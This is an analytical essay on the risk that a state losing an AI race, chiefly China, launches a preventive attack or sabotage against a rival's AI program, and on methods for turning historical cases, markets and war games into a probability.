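A weaker state that is losing ground might also try to repair its deterrent in dangerous ways. Rendall and colleagues think it might hand some nuclear decisions over to AI, and they mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch. The state would be trying to avoid both war and submission, but a false alarm could then lead to a nuclear launch. Fear of an AI lead could thus raise the risk of nuclear war even if no government decided on a preventive attack.

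### What Chinese leaders might believe

In another chapter of the same volume, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is really advancing. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and missile defense, a government that did not believe him might attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces.

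Mueller also suggests that China might not want to stop American progress. It could act as a "fast follower", letting the United States take the risks of building advanced AI first and then trying to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AI that belonged to a private company.

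That last doubt may be weak. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If senior leaders think the same way, a breakthrough at a private American laboratory would worry them about as much as one at a government laboratory.

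Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons both for and against expecting China to recognize the danger. Chinese intelligence services are capable, and American AI companies probably cannot keep them out. But influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT, will lead to superintelligence. If the skeptics are wrong, China could be working on other designs when the United States succeeds. Even stealing all of a laboratory's files would not tell China how a new technology will affect the balance of power.

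The speed of progress also matters. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to see the danger and respond if the change took months or years. A faster change could take China by surprise, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney's 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power applies only if the United States has superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. Chinese leaders could agree that this would be a disaster and still see no need to attack because they expect to stay close behind.

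Governments have been slow to accept unwelcome technical news even when they had physical evidence. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their atomic monopoly was over, and changed their minds only after seeing more intelligence. An advance in AI leaves no such physical evidence, so it would be easier for officials in a lagging government to keep doubting it. This probably makes a deliberate attack less likely early in a race. It could also mean that leaders become alarmed all at once, after a public demonstration they cannot dismiss.

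Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether a faster race would make such shocks more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk of miscalculation comes in a long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives, when each side is guessing about the other. She thinks a quicker and more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage thinks that speed itself makes companies and governments careless. Openness helps only if the facts are reassuring. If Fearon is right, showing a rival that its submarines are still safe would calm it, but if Pimpale is right, accurate information might convince the rival to attack.

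### How doubt and restraint work together

In Patell and Guest's model, a laggard weighs the chance that the leader will dominate it, which depends on both the leader's ability and its intentions. If the laggard doubts that the leader will ever have that ability, the leader needs to give less reassurance about its intentions.

The table uses the invented figures from earlier. Under those figures, a lagging state whose attack would succeed launches it only if the chance of domination is above 20 percent.

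| Laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage | Highest chance of aggressive intent at which the laggard still holds back |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 64% | 31% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

A laggard that is certain the leader will become dominant prefers peace only if it is at least 80 percent sure of the leader's goodwill, which is a lot of trust to expect from a rival. If it puts the chance of dominance at 25 percent, it can think the leader is probably hostile and still prefer peace. Below 20 percent, it prefers peace whatever it believes about the leader's intentions. Technical arguments like Fearon's can therefore do more to preserve peace than the leader's promises, provided the laggard's own experts accept them.

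A dominant leader might disregard any penalty for breaking a promise, so Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees," steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy a rival's independence later. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. Developers cannot yet ensure that their systems will always follow such instructions, and a foreign government would need a way to check that the instructions were still in place.

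Delaney adds a reason why a dominant leader might leave its rivals alone even without a guarantee. A leader with a decisive advantage would win a confrontation but could still suffer losses. If AI was making the American economy grow explosively, a campaign to overthrow the Chinese government could waste resources and lose the gains from trade. American cities might also be destroyed if some Chinese missiles had survived. This could reassure a laggard a little, though few governments would want to depend on a stronger rival deciding that an attack wasn't worth the losses.

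A more practical kind of restraint has a Cold War precedent. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable when it could have tried harder to gain the ability to win a nuclear war. An AI leader might similarly avoid undermining its rival's submarines and missiles, for example by not using AI to build a nationwide missile defense. A rival could check this more easily than it could check the contents of a model, because interceptors and radars are large. The reassurance would be weaker if the leader could change its mind and use AI to build interceptors very quickly.

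Mueller is cautious about how much any of this could achieve between Washington and Beijing. A country's reputation changes slowly, and foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He also points out that safety and reassurance conflict, because a leading country that protects its data centers perfectly removes one of the ways its rival could punish it for bad behavior. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the two countries will be as hostile in ten years as they are now, especially in forecasts in which everything else changes.

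### The size of the lead and the signals in 2026

The 2025 estimates mentioned earlier put the American lead over China at a matter of months. In the RAND volume, Vaynman and Volpe expected the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, citing DeepSeek's success despite American controls on chip exports. They also argued that even a temporary lead would leave everyone unsure how large it was or how long it would last, which would discourage dramatic moves. This evidence suggests that an attack is less likely, because a state that is only months behind can reasonably hope to catch up.

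But a lead of a few months may be starting to matter more. Brundage wrote that decisions at private companies were already changing the competitive balance within weeks or months. The effect on power depends on the difference between what the two countries' systems can do, which depends on the leader's pace as well as the length of the delay. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research, a six-month delay would equal a year of progress at the old rate, and if it made research ten times faster, the same delay would equal five years. The reliance on AI coding agents that Rendall and colleagues noted may be the start of such an acceleration. That evidence suggests a more decisive lead, and more fear in China if it notices the acceleration and cannot speed up its own research to match.

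American officials have done little to calm such fears. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance". In September 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, the president said that the United States was "leading China, and all others", and would continue to do so. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Mueller advises leaders with insecure rivals not to oversell AI's military potential, but he concedes that AI companies influence perceptions more than the American government does, and the companies attract investment by promising a revolution. These statements would suggest to a suspicious reader in Beijing that the United States expects an AI lead to be decisive and intends to have it.

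The United States has been less consistent in its policy than in its speeches. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was sure the winner of the AI race would rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to compete. The sales also help China stay close. They therefore give China less reason to attack than the president's statements do, and Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict.

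Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has kept its AI work as secret as the nuclear powers kept their nuclear work. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and attributes the idea that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Some of them may believe it, while others, particularly in the technology industry, stand to gain from exaggerating the threat.

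China's apparent calm is the best evidence that it does not yet fear domination by American AI. If Chinese officials thought their country's survival was at stake, they would probably be spending and organizing on a scale that was hard to hide. Their calm is weaker evidence of what they will think later. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if it came to accept the American account of the competition. If that happened only after American research had accelerated, China would have less time to catch up. Its government may have felt no need to attack while the gap was small, but it would then have to decide quickly whether to attack or accept a large gap.

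## Turning the record into a probability

To put a number on that choice, a forecaster first has to define the event precisely enough that two people could later agree on whether it had happened. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. Its question *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* at first counted any airstrike. After traders pointed out that an attack had already damaged a data center in Ukraine, its author excluded strikes that are part of a wider conflict. Then, in April 2026, an American-Israeli airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which Iranian news agencies described as part of the country's AI infrastructure. No trader disputed what the strike had hit, but they disagreed about whether it counted under the question's wording. One argued that it did because the strike had singled out the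 computing center. Others replied that the war was already under way and that strikes in Ukraine had not counted.

### Stating the event

A usable description of the event names the attacker, the target, the means, the period and any condition. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that, before 2036 and outside any war already under way, the Chinese government orders an act that delays the leading American AI project by at least six months. The estimate could be conditional on Chinese leaders believing that the American lead will soon be decisive.

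Changing any part of the question can change the probability. Russia might be more likely than China to attack because, as Delaney notes, Russia has no other way to compete in AI. If China were close to AGI first, the attacker might be the United States, which is the case CNAS considered. The six-month threshold comes from Delaney. A forecaster should also estimate covert sabotage and open attack separately, because the fear of nuclear retaliation applies mainly to open attack.

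The condition attached to the estimate probably matters most. In the RAND study that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring decisive military advantages, so a probability that assumes this belief should be much higher than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Chinese leaders will come to believe this by 2036, and a 15 percent chance that they will attack if they do. The chance of an attack that comes about in this way is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percent. Two analysts who agree on all of this could still report different figures, 15 percent or 3 percent, depending on whether they assume the belief.

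Delaney's estimate of a 42 percent chance of an effective Chinese attack applies only if the United States is on course to develop superintelligence alone. A reader who sees a 50 percent chance of that by 2036 would halve the estimate to 21 percent.

Outsiders could not easily check what Chinese leaders believe. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copies, avoids this problem by requiring the attacker to give its reason. It covers any state that commits or threatens an act of aggression before 2030 explicitly because of another state's advances in AI. A threat must be direct, such as a head of state saying "do this or we will attack", rather than speculation about a hypothetical case. Requiring a stated reason makes the question easier to settle, but it excludes deniable sabotage, the kind of attack the nuclear record gives most reason to expect.

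### What few cases can show

Suppose a forecaster finds ten past cases that fit the event well, and none of them ended in an attack. The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't make an attack impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such situations in the eighteenth century, which amounts to adding one imaginary case of each outcome. If s of n cases ended in an attack, the estimate for the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is

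(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12 ≈ 8%

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With so few cases, this assumption has a large effect on the result. Some statisticians prefer to add only half an imaginary case of each outcome, which gives about 4.5 percent.

Ten cases without an attack are also consistent with a wide range of attack rates. If the true rate were 26 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of no attack in ten cases (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At 95 percent confidence, the ten cases therefore rule out only rates above about 26 percent.

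| Comparable cases, none ending in an attack | Laplace's estimate | Highest rate the cases leave open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

The closest comparison to attacking an American or Chinese AI program is a peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival. There are perhaps two good cases of a state considering one, the Soviet Union against China in 1969 and Libya against Israel after the Osirak raid. Neither state attacked, but two cases rule out very little, as the first row shows.

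These calculations treat the cases as independent, like coin tosses, but real cases often aren't. Germany's decisions against preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905 came from the same military tradition, so they are less informative than decisions by three unrelated states would be. If ten cases contain only as much information as five independent ones, Laplace's estimate rises from 8 to 14 percent and the upper limit from 26 to 45 percent.

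A reference class that includes some attacks can be just as uncertain. Rivals openly attacked three of the nine nuclear programs they had seriously considered attacking, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/11, or 36 percent. The 95 percent range runs from about 7 to 70 percent. That range is probably still too narrow for predicting Chinese behavior, because Israel took part in all three attacks.

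### The dispute over reference classes

A race between the United States and China is a rivalry between great powers, a contest over a new technology and a confrontation between nuclear states, and each description suggests a different set of past cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: an event's probability can depend on how one classifies it. They usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If so, a forecaster who calls an estimate a personal judgment still has to decide which comparisons should inform it.

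With thousands of cases, an analyst could try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that best predicted cases left out of the calculation. Preventive attacks are too rare for this, so two analysts can choose different, reasonable groupings and have no agreed way to decide which is better.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters in large tournaments, advises starting from the "outside view", meaning how often similar things have happened, and then adjusting for the details of the case. This protects forecasters from being carried away by a vivid story, such as one in which a desperate government bombs its rival's data centers. But most questions in Tetlock's tournaments concerned the next year or so and had closer precedents than a race to superintelligence has.

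In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people now also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The looser methods may be sound, but we have less reason to trust them. Someone who says that "on the outside view" China won't attack may have counted past cases, or may only feel that bombing data centers is too strange to happen.

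Kokotajlo also rejects the argument that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. If people had seen it arrive many times, past frequencies would be a much better guide to the next time. The essay distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By this standard, Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in 1945 are analogies for a state that is behind in AI. They help show what officials might think, but they don't give a rate of attack.

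Tetlock's advice still holds despite this criticism if forecasters say which cases they counted and why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that policymakers ask the same of any AI proposal, including those that rely on a reference class without naming it. It also suggests asking whether evidence that could change the assessment will arrive in time. Evidence about attacks on AI programs may come too late, because the most informative evidence would be the first attack.

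### Mixing reference classes

A forecaster who cannot choose one class can use several, weighting each by their probability that the AI case will behave like the cases in it. The rates and weights in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Reference class | Rate of attack | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of rivalry between two powers | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 points |
| Threatening weapons programs | 15% | 0.3 | 4.5 points |
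| Power shifts that one side thought it might not survive | 40% | 0.2 | 8 points |
| **Mixture** | | **1.0** | **13%** |

More than half of the total comes from the class with the smallest weight. If the rate for the first class were a tenth of a percent, the total would fall only from 13 to 12.6 percent. Moving a tenth of the weight from the first class to the third would raise the total from 13 to about 17 percent. So proving that preventive war is even rarer would barely change this forecast. The forecaster would learn far more by finding out whether governments will see AI as an ordinary rivalry or as a threat to their survival.

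A forecaster can include a theory in the mixture alongside the historical classes. Suppose the event being forecast includes sabotage, and the forecaster gives MAIM, the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, a 10 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that the forecaster takes MAIM to imply a 90 percent rate of attack. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the combined estimate rises from 13 to about 21 percent. Someone who thinks MAIM is probably wrong should therefore still allow for it.

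The weights should change as new cases come in. If the next comparable case passes without an attack, the classes with low rates become a little more plausible, and the estimate for the following case falls from 13 to about 10 percent. If it ends in an attack, the estimate rises to about 30 percent, because an attack would be very unlikely if the 1 percent class were the right one.

Kokotajlo uses the term "foxy aggregation" for averaging several methods with intuitive weights, and warns that people mistake something like it for Tetlock's advice. The criticism is fair if someone presents the 13 percent as a finding. The mixture is more useful for showing which judgments matter, since anyone who rejects the result can see which weight or rate to change.

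### Updating the odds

Another method is to start from a broad base rate and adjust it for evidence about AI. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A starting probability of 2 percent, close to the earlier rough figure for two particular powers over ten years, is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if an attack follows ÷ probability of the evidence if no attack follows)

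If the evidence is 5 times more likely when an attack follows than when one does not, the odds of an attack become 5 to 49, a probability of 5/54, or about 9 percent. If it is 20 times more likely, the odds become 20 to 49 and the probability about 29 percent.

Evidence can raise the odds of an attack by a factor of 20 only if it has at most a 5 percent chance of appearing when no attack follows, because its chance of appearing before an attack cannot exceed 100 percent. Alarming talk doesn't meet this standard. Senior American officers and officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1950, but no such war followed.

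The proposal from CNAS to consider strikes on Chinese data centers should also have a small factor, because think tanks publish bold proposals in peaceful decades too. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and wants the United States to begin preparing drills (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also thinks American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify a strike, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026; the title means "'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers"). The same article quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. If the proposal is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a world where the United States later attacks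 as in one where it doesn't, it raises a 2 percent estimate of an American attack only to 3 percent.

Evidence against an attack has a factor below 1. A forecaster might decide that Mazarr's practical objections to MAIM halve the odds of an open attack, a factor of 0.5. Multiplying this by a factor of 5 for the evidence on the other side gives 2.5, which raises the probability from 2 percent to about 5 percent. Multiplying factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten articles that repeat the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* should count as little more than one.

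A forecaster can easily count the same difference between AI and past cases twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.2 to the class with a 40 percent rate because an AI lead might be permanent, and arrives at 13 percent. If the forecaster then multiplies the odds by 5 for the same reason, the estimate rises to 43 percent. Using the argument once gives either 13 percent, through the mixture, or 9 percent, by multiplying the odds of a 2 percent estimate by 5. Double counting can also make an estimate too low, for instance when a forecaster counts only rivalries between nuclear powers and then cuts the rate again because both sides have nuclear weapons.

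To avoid this, a forecaster can write down why they gave each class its weight and leave those reasons out of the later update. A forecaster who chose the classes based on the size of the threat, for example, could still adjust for how easily a rival can see the leader's progress, or for the rival's chance of catching up by stealing the leader's models.

Comparing odds is also a way to check someone else's forecast. Going from 2 percent to Delaney's 42 percent multiplies the odds by about 35. Much of the gap arises because only Delaney's figure includes cyberattacks and assumes an American monopoly on superintelligence. Anyone who quoted 42 percent as the chance of war would need to explain the 35-fold increase in the odds.

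Past cases can help set the starting estimate and show how often a warning sign appeared in rivalries that stayed peaceful. They cannot directly show how likely today's evidence about AI would be if an attack were coming, because no state has attacked a rival's leading AI program. Two careful people could therefore agree on every past case and still disagree about the probability of an attack, with one estimating 5 percent and the other 29 percent.

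### Forecasts and war games

Existing forecasts come close to the event defined above, but none matches it. *AI Warning Signs* stood at 59 percent in September 2025, with about ten traders, but it counts threats as well as attacks, and a government can make a threat much more easily than it can attack. The market on an airstrike before 2035, at 68 percent with 70 traders, would also count a strike made for reasons unrelated to AI.

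Two other markets show how much the wording matters. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89 percent. The question specifies the relevant motive, but the attacker doesn't have to be a state, and a failed attack can count. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7 percent, but it had only three traders and covers a much shorter period. A reader could cite the first market to argue that attacks are almost certain, or the second to argue that they are unlikely, even though the two sets of traders may not disagree.

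In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, the median of 36 forecasts was 10 percent in October 2024. It had fallen to 8 percent by November 2025, according to the page of a related question by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024). These figures cover world wars with any cause, so the forecasters presumably thought a world war that began with an attack on an AI program was less likely. They could still have thought a limited attack much more likely than such a war.

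On another question by will_aldred, forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. This estimate helps in judging whether a laggard would have reason to fear the leader, but it isn't the chance that the laggard would attack, because the laggard might try to restore its deterrent instead.

Delaney's estimate fits the event best because it specifies the attacker, the target, the possible means and the minimum delay, though it sets no date. Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent but also notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to respond forcefully. Someone who thinks the United States would fight on should therefore lower both the 60 percent chance of a Chinese attack and the chance that the United States backs down. A forecast that excludes existing wars would also leave out attacks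 during a war over Taiwan, which Delaney's estimate does not exclude.

One RAND team ran 52 two-hour games on AGI crises in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations but not how often players attacked a rival's program. In a scenario that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, China starts a crash program to build AGI, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI. Participants concentrated on finding out what was really happening in both countries and on how the American government should work with the company.

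By contrast, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in military conflict. The difference may come from the scenarios, since players whose rival starts close to victory have to choose between force and defeat, while players who start with a disputed claim can ask for more intelligence. The rate of attack across many games would therefore depend heavily on which crises the designers wrote. Players also know that nobody will retaliate against their cities.

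A formal model has a similar limitation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a simple game between rivals and adds complications one at a time. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the competition less stable, while dangers that threaten both sides could create conditions for cooperation. The model shows what rational players would do given the payoffs it assumes. To get a probability of attack from it, a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely real governments are to believe they face those payoffs.
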